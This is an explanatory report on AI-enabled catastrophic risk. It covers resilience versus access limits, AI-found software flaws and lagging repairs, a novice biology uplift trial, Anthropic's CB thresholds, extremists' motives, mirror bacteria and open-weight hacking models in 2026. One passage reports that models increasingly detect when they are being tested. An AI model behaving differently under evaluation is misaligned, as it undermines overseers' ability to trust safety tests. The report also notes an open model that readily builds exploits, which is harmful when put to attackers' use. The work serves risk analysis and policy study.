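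The remedies are treatments, vaccines, and protective equipment that lets nurses and power workers keep doing their jobs. Vaccines usually arrive last, and the earlier measures keep people alive until then. The categories overlap, since clean air helps both at the start of an outbreak and later on.

Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. Governments could forbid this in some fields, require a person to review important decisions, and remove AI systems that decide badly. These measures require that someone can still remove the AI, so they fit Critch's story of automated companies better than Toner's worry about machines that can outwit their supervisors.

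Most adaptation is slow. British road deaths fell because of speed limits, safety campaigns and more careful pedestrians, and societies took decades to act on the evidence about smoking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make society resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested."

### What happened with worms and bug-finders

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan draw more encouragement from history. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that the internet made a new kind of attack possible. Worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, did billions of dollars of damage, and a 15-year-old could bring down a leading shopping site. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their products automatically, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better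 at distributing fixes. Governments didn't respond by restricting access to computers.

Kapoor and Narayanan's other example is automated bug-finding. For years, free tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders gained more because they had fuller access to their own systems and an industry willing to pay for the work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should need exceptional restrictions when society adapted to those tools without any.

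One answer is that the older tools mostly found flaws, and a skilled person had to work out how to exploit them, whereas a model like GPT-6 Astra can do both. The worms are also an imperfect precedent for biology, because a company can restore a ruined computer from a backup, and defenders learned from the damage each worm did how to stop the next one. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a time and that schools, hospitals and power grids are in danger now.

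Their stronger argument is about what happens when a defence fails. Nonproliferation depends on controlling access to the models, so one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it everywhere. Resilience spreads protection across many places, so if DNA screening fails, the air filters still work. *AI as Normal Technology*, their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, made resilience the general approach to catastrophic risk.

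### Defence without a central protector

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version "d/acc", for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Like Bostrom, he wants protective technology to arrive before dangerous technology, but unlike Bostrom, he also wants it to work without giving more power to a central authority, which may be the source of the danger. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) gives the example of Covid-19, which he thinks may have come from government-funded research.

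He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Scientists publish the sequence of the virus, and people update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most rely on the filters already in their buildings. About 60 per cent put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Within two months the disease has disappeared, whereas twenty years earlier it might have been five times worse than Covid-19. All these measures are voluntary, but the scenario depends on people having bought the filters and testers before the outbreak.

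Buterin also sees a political reason to favour defence. He thinks free and decentralized societies do best where people can easily protect themselves. Where attack is easier, he expects a period of conflict and then rule by whoever is strongest.

### How much delay is acceptable

Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan, and Buterin all want more defence, but they disagree about restricting access in the meantime. Toner is the most comfortable with restrictions. She supports keeping the newest models private for the months or years before openly available equivalents appear, as long as people use the delay to prepare.

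Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions can help in the short run, and they don't object strongly to chip export controls or to voluntary tests before a model's release. But they think restrictions gain at most a few months. They oppose licences for models and bans on open weights, partly because they fear that government powers would keep growing.

Buterin dislikes identity checks and secret development, so trusted access has little appeal for him. He would begin by making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that weren't enough, he would accept a worldwide cut of 90 to 99 per cent in available computing power for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless major international bodies approved their continued use every week. These bodies could not approve one chip without approving all of them, so armies and favoured companies would have to stop too.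 He sees both liability and the pause as stopgaps because he expects whatever runs on a supercomputer to run on a laptop about five years later.

Others see less need to choose between preparation and control. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages to give society time to adapt. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), on the risks of open-weight models, supports preparation but warns that it must not replace efforts to control risks at their source. This warning seems right for any threat that society isn't yet ready for, since an outbreak will be much worse if it comes before air filters are installed.

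### When both sides have the same tool

Defenders can gain more than attackers from the same model if they use it first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a new model finds 90 of them. If the model finds the same 90 for everybody, and a company runs it early and fixes them all, a criminal who runs it later will find none. But if each search finds a different, random 90 per cent, the criminal will find about nine of the ten remaining flaws, and one may be enough for an attack.

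In that case the defender has to keep looking. A second search would leave about one flaw, and a third would probably leave none. According to an argument on Willison's blog, security comes down to spending, and defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers do. Willison adds that users of an open-source program can share this cost, which gives them an advantage over a company that writes its own version.

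As in OpenAI's open-source project, repairs have lagged behind discoveries. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 75. Each repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted repairs for 0.8 per cent of everything Anthropic's models had found. That total includes minor and unconfirmed flaws, so the percentage makes the lag look worse than it is. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier found the low number of repairs strange and complained that Anthropic had released too few details for anyone to explain it.

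Organizations that control their own code have done much better, working at a speed that volunteers who maintain programs in their spare time can't match. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, and Anthropic's business customers used one of its weaker models to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Attackers haven't exploited most of the new flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found monthly disclosures doubled between January and August, but attackers had used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed this year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* gives VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year, which indicate that attackers exploit flaws found with AI about as often as other flaws.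 VulnCheck's researcher concluded that, for now, AI was more likely to help defenders.

However, the number of flaws exploited each month has risen by about two-thirds. Google counted 141 in eight months, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. Its researchers suspect that attackers are using AI to study published repairs and then attack people who haven't installed them. An AI agent discovered one flaw that attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure. These counts exclude attacks that nobody noticed.

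Working faster can also be dangerous. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of flaws disclosed that year passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025, and that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to make repairs. They also mention a series of outages at large companies and government agencies that hurried repairs may have partly caused.

Buterin hopes to escape this cycle through formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does exactly what its designers specified. Bankless reports that he expects AI to make such proofs much more common. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, however much an attacker spends on looking for them, but it can't help if the designers specified the wrong thing.

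### Why people are harder to protect than software

A software company can copy a fix to a million computers in an hour and withdraw it if something goes wrong, whereas a vaccine's makers have to test it on volunteers, manufacture every dose and persuade people to take it. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, but even with enormous funding, mass vaccination began only in December.

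China's experience with COVID-19 shows how a country can waste the time it has gained to prepare. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon recall that China stopped the virus within its borders, and life there was then fairly normal for about two years. But its vaccines were weaker than the best Western ones, and too few old people took them. When the restrictions ended, a great many people died.

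Biological defence therefore has to rely more on protection that works before anyone knows what the disease is. Clean air and good masks help against almost any airborne disease, including one altered to escape existing vaccines, but they do much less against diseases that spread by other routes. Toner would also invest in drugs that work against many viruses and in factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. All of this takes years to build, longer than a buffer of a few months.

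### Who pays for everyone's protection

Suppose an air filter costs a restaurant $1,000 a year and saves it $400 in sick leave, while preventing $2,000 worth of illness among customers and the people they would have infected. The filter is worth its price to society, but the restaurant loses $600 a year on it. Many of the defences that supporters of this view propose have the same problem.

In computer security, Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about hospitals, ports and water companies. These organizations can't match what banks pay for security staff, and suppliers have little reason to design products for customers this small and varied. In the past, there were too few attackers to target most of them, but AI may make it easy to attack them all. Giving them a powerful model won't help if they have nobody to run it. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide who needs help first, pay for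 tools that suit them and send engineers to install them. One American programme is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems.

Buterin would make the owners of computers or other equipment liable if an AI took it over and used it to cause a catastrophe. This would give a large company reason to improve its security, but a poor hospital might go bankrupt, so liability works best alongside public money. For projects that no business can profit from, Buterin has designed funding schemes in which many people judge which work matters most. He admits that earlier schemes became popularity contests and neglected the obscure software that everything else depends on.

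Governments could pay for all of this but often don't. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience requires laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Restrictions also put the cost on the companies that created the danger, which many people find fair. If governments can't manage the slower work, the case for relying on resilience is weaker in practice than in theory.

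### If one successful attack is enough

Societies usually adapt by learning from their failures. Car makers added seat belts and airbags after many people had died in crashes, but each crash killed few people, so society could learn from it. If a single attack ended civilization, nobody could improve the defences afterwards.

Preparation can still reduce the risk. If better defences cut the success rate in the earlier calculation from one attempt in ten to one in a hundred, the ten-year risk would fall from 63 to about 10 per cent. But the risk would be 26 per cent over thirty years and 63 per cent over a century. If the number of capable people also grew tenfold, the ten-year risk would return to 63 per cent. Defences against such an attack therefore have to keep improving for as long as the ability to carry it out keeps spreading. This makes each year that the spread is delayed more valuable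 than Kapoor and Narayanan allow.

Defences can also limit the harm from events that would otherwise be catastrophic. With clean air, early detection and enough masks, a disease that might have killed millions could end after a few thousand cases, and officials could learn from it. An epidemic takes weeks to grow, so a prepared society has time to respond. Any response would come too late to save a city from one of Bostrom's home-made nuclear bombs once it had gone off.

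## Whether a lone actor could kill on a vast scale, and whether any would try

No one outside a government is known to have built a nuclear weapon. A chemical attack harms only the people exposed to it, whereas a contagious disease could keep spreading after a single release. Research on how AI might help a lone actor kill on a vast scale has therefore concentrated on biology.

### A trial with 153 novices

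*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether AI helped novices learn the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to teach themselves these skills. The researchers used a harmless virus and recruited only people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant work.

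Seventy-six randomly chosen participants could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Everyone worked alone on five tasks. They had safety training but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

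The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but each of those gaps could have been due to chance. The clearest gap was in growing human cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Among people who came to nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 per cent, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

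The models gave usable instructions for routine work such as looking after cells. They did worse on tasks that required particular pieces of DNA, often recommending the wrong ones, and a beginner is unlikely to notice such a mistake. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while the people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

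### How much the result rules out

A trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues' main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of its level without AI to AI multiplying it by 2.6. With a starting rate of 6.6 per cent, that range runs from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

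The researchers had expected many more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Both the researchers and the people they surveyed overestimated how well the beginners would do and how much AI would help them.

When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers did the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. But it suggests that AI helped modestly and might have led to more successes in a longer trial.

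The trial does show that mid-2025 models could not enable most beginners to complete such work within two months, since 73 of the 77 failed. A real attacker would also have a harder time than the participants, who had a stocked laboratory and did not have to hide what they were doing. Their tasks were separate and partly simplified, so nobody had to complete a whole project.

The trial rules out much less about the models of December 2026. GPT-5 came out when the trial had about two weeks left, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several much stronger models. People have also become better at using AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

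### Stronger models and more skilled users

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Failing to rule out such help is a low bar, and Anthropic has since tried to be more exact by setting two thresholds.

The first threshold, CB-1, covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. The second, CB-2, covers new weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need. CB-1 therefore matters most for a lone actor, while CB-2 mainly concerns governments and large organizations.

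In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it treats the model as having passed the first threshold, and applies the matching safeguards, because it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes. It judged the model to be below the second threshold, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and about Mythos 5.2 in November.

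The result closest to the second threshold came from an exercise in protecting crops. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to work out how to defend rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The judges thought the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

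Anthropic also asked five teams of three to plan a biological catastrophe on paper. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift from AI on most parts of the problem, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

In Anthropic's tests on chemistry, the model gave more help to people who already knew more. A chemist can spot an arithmetic error or an overconfident plan, which matters because the model presented figures it had invented as confidently as ones it had looked up. This is some evidence against Amodei's worry that the least skilled attackers may gain the most. But the tests also found that people without relevant expertise did much better with the model than with the internet alone, and even these "non-experts" had doctorates. The groups were also very small, with seven chemists using the model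 and three working without it.

Mythos 5.2 did somewhat better than earlier models in similar exercises. In one, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. Yet judges have never scored a team's report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still cites barely relevant research and mistakes small variations for new ideas. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model falls short of the second threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have changed its conclusion. He also doubted that this kind of testing would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

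His doubt seems reasonable. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 verdict, notes that the verdict depends heavily on exercises that need a lot of human labour. Such exercises are slow and small, while new models come out every few months. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly detect tests, which makes every kind of test less trustworthy.

There is therefore little evidence of how well people work in a real laboratory with current models. Hong and colleagues observed laboratory work, but the models used are now far out of date, and Anthropic tested current models mostly on plans, questions and computer tasks.

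### From a good answer to a pandemic

A model can answer questions about viruses better than most virologists and still be of limited use to someone who wants to make a virus. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) is a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists correctly answered 22 per cent of the questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 44 per cent of the test. In Hong and colleagues' study, the participants with AI had access to o3, but 95 per cent of them failed to complete the central tasks.

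The hardest part of many real problems is working out what to ask. In a written test, the virologist who wrote the question has already done this by deciding which facts matter. A beginner whose cell culture is dying may not know it, let alone know which of ten possible causes to mention. Laboratory work also takes practice and patience, and a mistake in the first week may not become visible until the fourth.

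To cause a pandemic, an attacker who succeeds in the laboratory would still need the organism to survive outside it and pass easily from person to person, in a population with some immunity and with doctors trying to stop it. Nobody can be sure in advance that it would, and an attacker can't test it on the public without giving the plan away. Many dangerous germs, including anthrax, don't spread between people. The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001 killed five people, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point.

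As an invented example, suppose that a would-be attacker has a one-in-ten chance of making a sound plan, a one-in-ten chance of carrying it out in the laboratory, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that the result spreads widely. The overall chance of success is then one in 10,000. An AI model that made every plan sound would raise this to one in 1,000, the most that help with planning alone could achieve. A model that doubled the odds at all three stages would multiply the overall chance by eight. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps only with planning or also with the physical work, for example by running automated laboratories.

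Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, similarly divide the danger into the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the harm each one does. They think AI will probably increase the first two by making planning easier. They consider greater harm a realistic but less likely possibility, because the physical obstacles remain. They estimate only the direction of each change, so we can't tell from their work whether the danger will grow by a tenth or tenfold.

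They also point out that people can learn practical skills from other people. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and investigators have looked into reports that cartel members joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones. The attacks had multiplied well before those reports, so the training can't explain the rise. Still, the reports illustrate how people could learn skills in a war that they can't learn from a chatbot.

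### Why Aum Shinrikyo killed so few

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that Bostrom mentions, wanted to kill on a vast scale and had far more money and staff than any lone actor. At its height it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some of them trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a final war was coming and that only his followers would survive. He and two dozen followers ran for parliament in 1990 and lost badly. Soon afterwards he began preparing to kill members of the public on a large scale.

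For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a Center for a New American Security study, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the sect and concluded that its biological programme had failed completely. Members released what they believed to be deadly toxins and germs several times in the early 1990s, but nobody is known to have died from these releases. Scientists later found that the sect's anthrax was a harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine.

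The chemical programme was more successful. Nerve gas killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. The sect prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and this haste probably saved many lives.

Danzig and colleagues trace the failures partly to a lack of the practical skill that scientists usually learn by working beside other scientists. Asahara also gave important jobs to people he trusted, whether or not they were the best qualified, and members had reason to fear reporting bad news because the sect killed dissenters. Yet the leaders kept trying despite repeated failures and accidents.

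An AI adviser might have corrected some of the sect's scientific mistakes, but it could not have made Asahara a better manager. A group like Aum could combine scientists, money and a skilled AI user, so it would be more like the teams in Anthropic's exercises than the novices Hong and colleagues studied. Evidence that beginners gain little from AI is therefore not very reassuring about such a group.

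The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist in the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, a lone attacker had expertise that Aum lacked but never tried to kill nearly as many people. Investigators suspected that he wanted to revive support for his vaccine research.

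### People who want everyone dead

Most terrorists want something that requires other people to be alive, such as territory, a new government or revenge that someone will notice. In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Torres looked for exceptions who might end humanity if they could do it by pressing a button. Torres found them among religious believers who want to bring about the end of the world, radical environmentalists who regard humans as a disease, and people who think ending all suffering would justify ending all life. Others had more personal reasons. One of the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 had written in his journal that no one should survive.

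A few people have gone beyond writing. In 1972, two college students in Chicago formed a group called RISE, which planned to kill most of humanity with disease and start again with a few chosen survivors. They later reduced the plan to an attack on their own region. Some horrified recruits told the authorities, and the police arrested both men before they hurt anybody.

On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. The clinic was closed to patients that day, and its stored embryos survived. He had left recordings objecting that nobody consents to being born. The FBI called the bombing terrorism and described him as having "nihilistic ideations". Prosecutors charged a second man, who they said shared his beliefs, with supplying materials. They also said the bomber had used an AI chat program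 to research explosives.

His beliefs were an extreme form of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. Most people who hold this view reject violence. He targeted one building, and there is no evidence that he tried to get anything more destructive than a bomb. Still, the case shows that someone can believe that human extinction would be good, find at least one sympathizer and be willing to die for that belief.

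### Why nobody can count them

The calculation about many actors requires knowing what share of capable people would try to cause a catastrophe in a given year. Counting hateful statements gives far too high a number, since hardly anyone who makes them acts on them. The number of past attempts may be too low a guide, because almost nobody has had the means. Someone who would have released a deadly disease in 1985, had it been easy, may have bought a gun instead or done nothing.

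Even if nobody able to start a deadly pandemic had ever tried, the number of future attempts would be very uncertain. Suppose that 10,000 people had had this ability for the past 20 years, a total of 200,000 person-years, and that none had used it. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as three attempts per 200,000 people a year. If a million people then gained the same ability, this rate would produce 15 attempts a year. A rate of one attempt per billion people a year would fit the record just as well, and would produce one attempt in a thousand years.

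Airline pilots may be the closest real test of whether anyone would try, since each of them can kill hundreds of people. In 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Investigators have blamed a handful of other crashes since the 1990s on a pilot's deliberate act, though some of those findings are disputed. If there are about 250,000 airline pilots and one such crash every six years, about one pilot in 1.5 million does this each year. That is close to the one in a million assumed in the earlier example of many actors. These pilots seem mainly to have wanted to die, and people who would kill everyone are presumably rarer. But airlines screen their pilots, so the rate among the unscreened public could be higher.

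Intentions are hard to judge even when a company can read what someone types, because an honest researcher and someone planning mass murder might ask the same questions for months. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had banned users in five cases where their work could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports that the users were working scientists and that the company could not say that any of them meant harm.

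### Why threats don't work on them

A government can deter another government by threatening to retaliate, because it knows whom to strike and the other side has cities to lose. A lone actor might release a disease anonymously, and investigators could take years to find the source. The threat of punishment also doesn't deter people who are willing to die, as the Palm Springs bomber was.

Making attacks likely to fail might discourage some people. Aum's persistence suggests that it would not discourage everyone, but it would still protect potential victims. The other traditional protection is that most large plots need helpers, and helpers talk, as RISE's recruits did. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could weaken this protection. Until now, an attacker could get expert advice only by confiding in another person. A chatbot could adapt its advice to each problem while keeping the plot secret.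 The risk of discovery would be lower with an open-weight model than with a closed one, whose developer might notice a worrying series of questions and call the police.

### What forecasters expect

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), Casper, Kamachee and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center imagine that a first large attack has already happened and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments made it possible. They finish with nine falsifiable predictions.

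In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper says he thinks such an attack will happen eventually, and that the risk is credible within months or a year or two, "if not now." He thinks it will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards, because a closed model with every available safeguard is very hard to misuse for long. He is more confident about computer attacks than about biology or chemistry, where researchers publish less and no major incident has yet occurred, though he mentions an attack in India whose perpetrators had consulted AI models about poisons.

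In the pre-mortem, an attack is major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The Tokyo subway attack, which was carried out without AI, meets that standard, and so would a computer attack that bankrupted several companies but killed nobody. Casper could easily be right about the first major attack, but that would be little evidence about whether anyone can kill millions.

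A larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), has a similar problem. It asked 272 experts about AI risks over the following five years. On average, they gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a better than one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or grave damage to something like democracy. They also gave each of the 24 risks on the list, including many that involve no violence, more than a 5 per cent chance of causing one. Forecasters had also overestimated AI's help in Hong and colleagues' trial, so these figures are better evidence of serious concern than of the true odds.

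Terrorism specialists are generally less alarmed. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect to build gradually, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. According to Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the study, guns, home-made bombs and vehicles accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade. Terrorists are short of time and hunted by the police, so they tend to choose methods that already work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* also finds that many of the feared uses are still hypothetical.

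*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, draws on a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They said the group had used leading AI models since 2023 to study failed attacks, develop new tactics and make its weapons more effective. None of this had produced a catastrophe, and it fits the gradual change CSIS expects.

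The sceptics' evidence, however, is about typical terrorists, who have practical aims and prefer reliable weapons. It is less informative about the rare person who wants to kill as many people as possible and would find a gun inadequate. Governments have exaggerated this danger before. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it feared that Saddam Hussein would give terrorists weapons of mass destruction, which he turned out not to have. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recalls that mistake but argues that the present warnings deserve more attention, because AI and synthetic biology may give educated terrorists abilities that earlier ones lacked.

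### What could destroy life itself

Even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors, because some people have unusual immune systems, some live in remote places, and others would have time to isolate themselves. Most germs also infect only a limited range of species. But disease can wipe out a species with no defence against it. Scheele and colleagues (*Science*, 2019) linked a single fungal disease to the decline of 501 amphibian species, including 90 they presumed extinct.

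In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might do similar damage to much of the living world. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right gloves, but all known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism made entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and as far as we know, evolution has never produced one.

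As Adamala and her co-authors explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, immune systems recognize many germs by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium's molecules would often have the wrong shape to be recognized, so it could multiply inside humans, animals and plants while their immune systems barely responded. Many of the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would also have difficulty attacking it, so it might spread through soil and water with few natural enemies.

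The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. That would be far worse than any known disease, though it would not end all life, since many microbes would probably survive. The scientists also acknowledged that much of this is inference, because no mirror bacterium exists to test. If one were made, it might grow too poorly to spread.

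No lone actor could make a mirror bacterium today. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that doing so was at least a decade away and would require large investments and several major advances, though it was written before AI sped up scientific research as much as it has in 2026. Its greater concern was that once a well-meaning laboratory had made the first mirror bacterium, making a second would be much easier, and people with far fewer resources might then be able to do it.

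They therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safety features, unless strong new evidence shows that the danger is not real. They also asked funders not to pay for work with that aim. Some of the authors had once hoped to make mirror cells themselves. The recommendation should do little to hold back medicine, because chemists can make individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, without making a living organism.

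In February 2025, many of the scientists, funders and policy experts at a conference in Asilomar, California, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it to be safe. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee later recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Compliance with both is voluntary, and scientists still disagree about how far research on mirror molecules can go before it makes a mirror cell too easy to build.

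This is close to the relinquishment that Joy proposed in 2000, and to Bostrom's advice to slow down a dangerous technology before anyone has it. Agreement has been relatively easy because no company sells mirror bacteria, no army is known to want them, and the few laboratories with the necessary skills can talk to one another. Anyone who proposes the same restraint for advanced AI has to persuade companies that already earn billions from it.

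## How long access can be limited: the spread of hacking ability in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. On 28 August, 143 days later, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could carry out some kinds of attack about as reliably as Mythos Preview. These events were an unplanned test of whether limiting access gives defenders useful time, and whether disaster follows when the limits fail.

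### What people expected in April

Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attackers would exploit more of the known but unrepaired flaws, and that the risk of large-scale disruption to essential services would rise over the following months. Others used stronger language. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin as saying it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe, and Mowshowitz expected chaos. Chmura's forecast, unlike Wiblin's, could come true without most people noticing.

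Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the hacking ability of its Mythos model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about 15 tests and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though anything from three to 13 months was plausible. The advance was clearest in building exploits, which use a known flaw to make software do what an attacker wants.

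It was harder to tell whether the model was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 3.6 times the 2025 level, but people had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. In curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In April, therefore, Anthropic mainly withheld the ability to turn flaws into working attacks, which is the ability to look for in the open models that followed.

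### Open models in June and July

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the American government barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models. According to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*, Anthropic's decision to switch off its models worldwide raised doubts about how much anyone could rely on American AI and created an opening for Chinese rivals. Limiting one model can push its users towards another with fewer limits.

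GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was good at hacking but well short of Mythos Preview. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. One of the centre's tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets towards taking control. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview 57 per cent. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused when testers simply set it to build exploits.

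Britain's AI Security Institute measured the gap in more detail in July. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to problems that usually need ten years' security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open Chinese model, was five months behind.

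The institute also tested the models on simulated networks. In one, an attacker who already has some access must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute concluded that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. In its tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

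Open models were also much cheaper to run. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both always solved. DeepSeek's model cost 28 cents on tasks where Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so a criminal could make about 45 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts help with attacks that sometimes work, but not with a step that the model can never complete.

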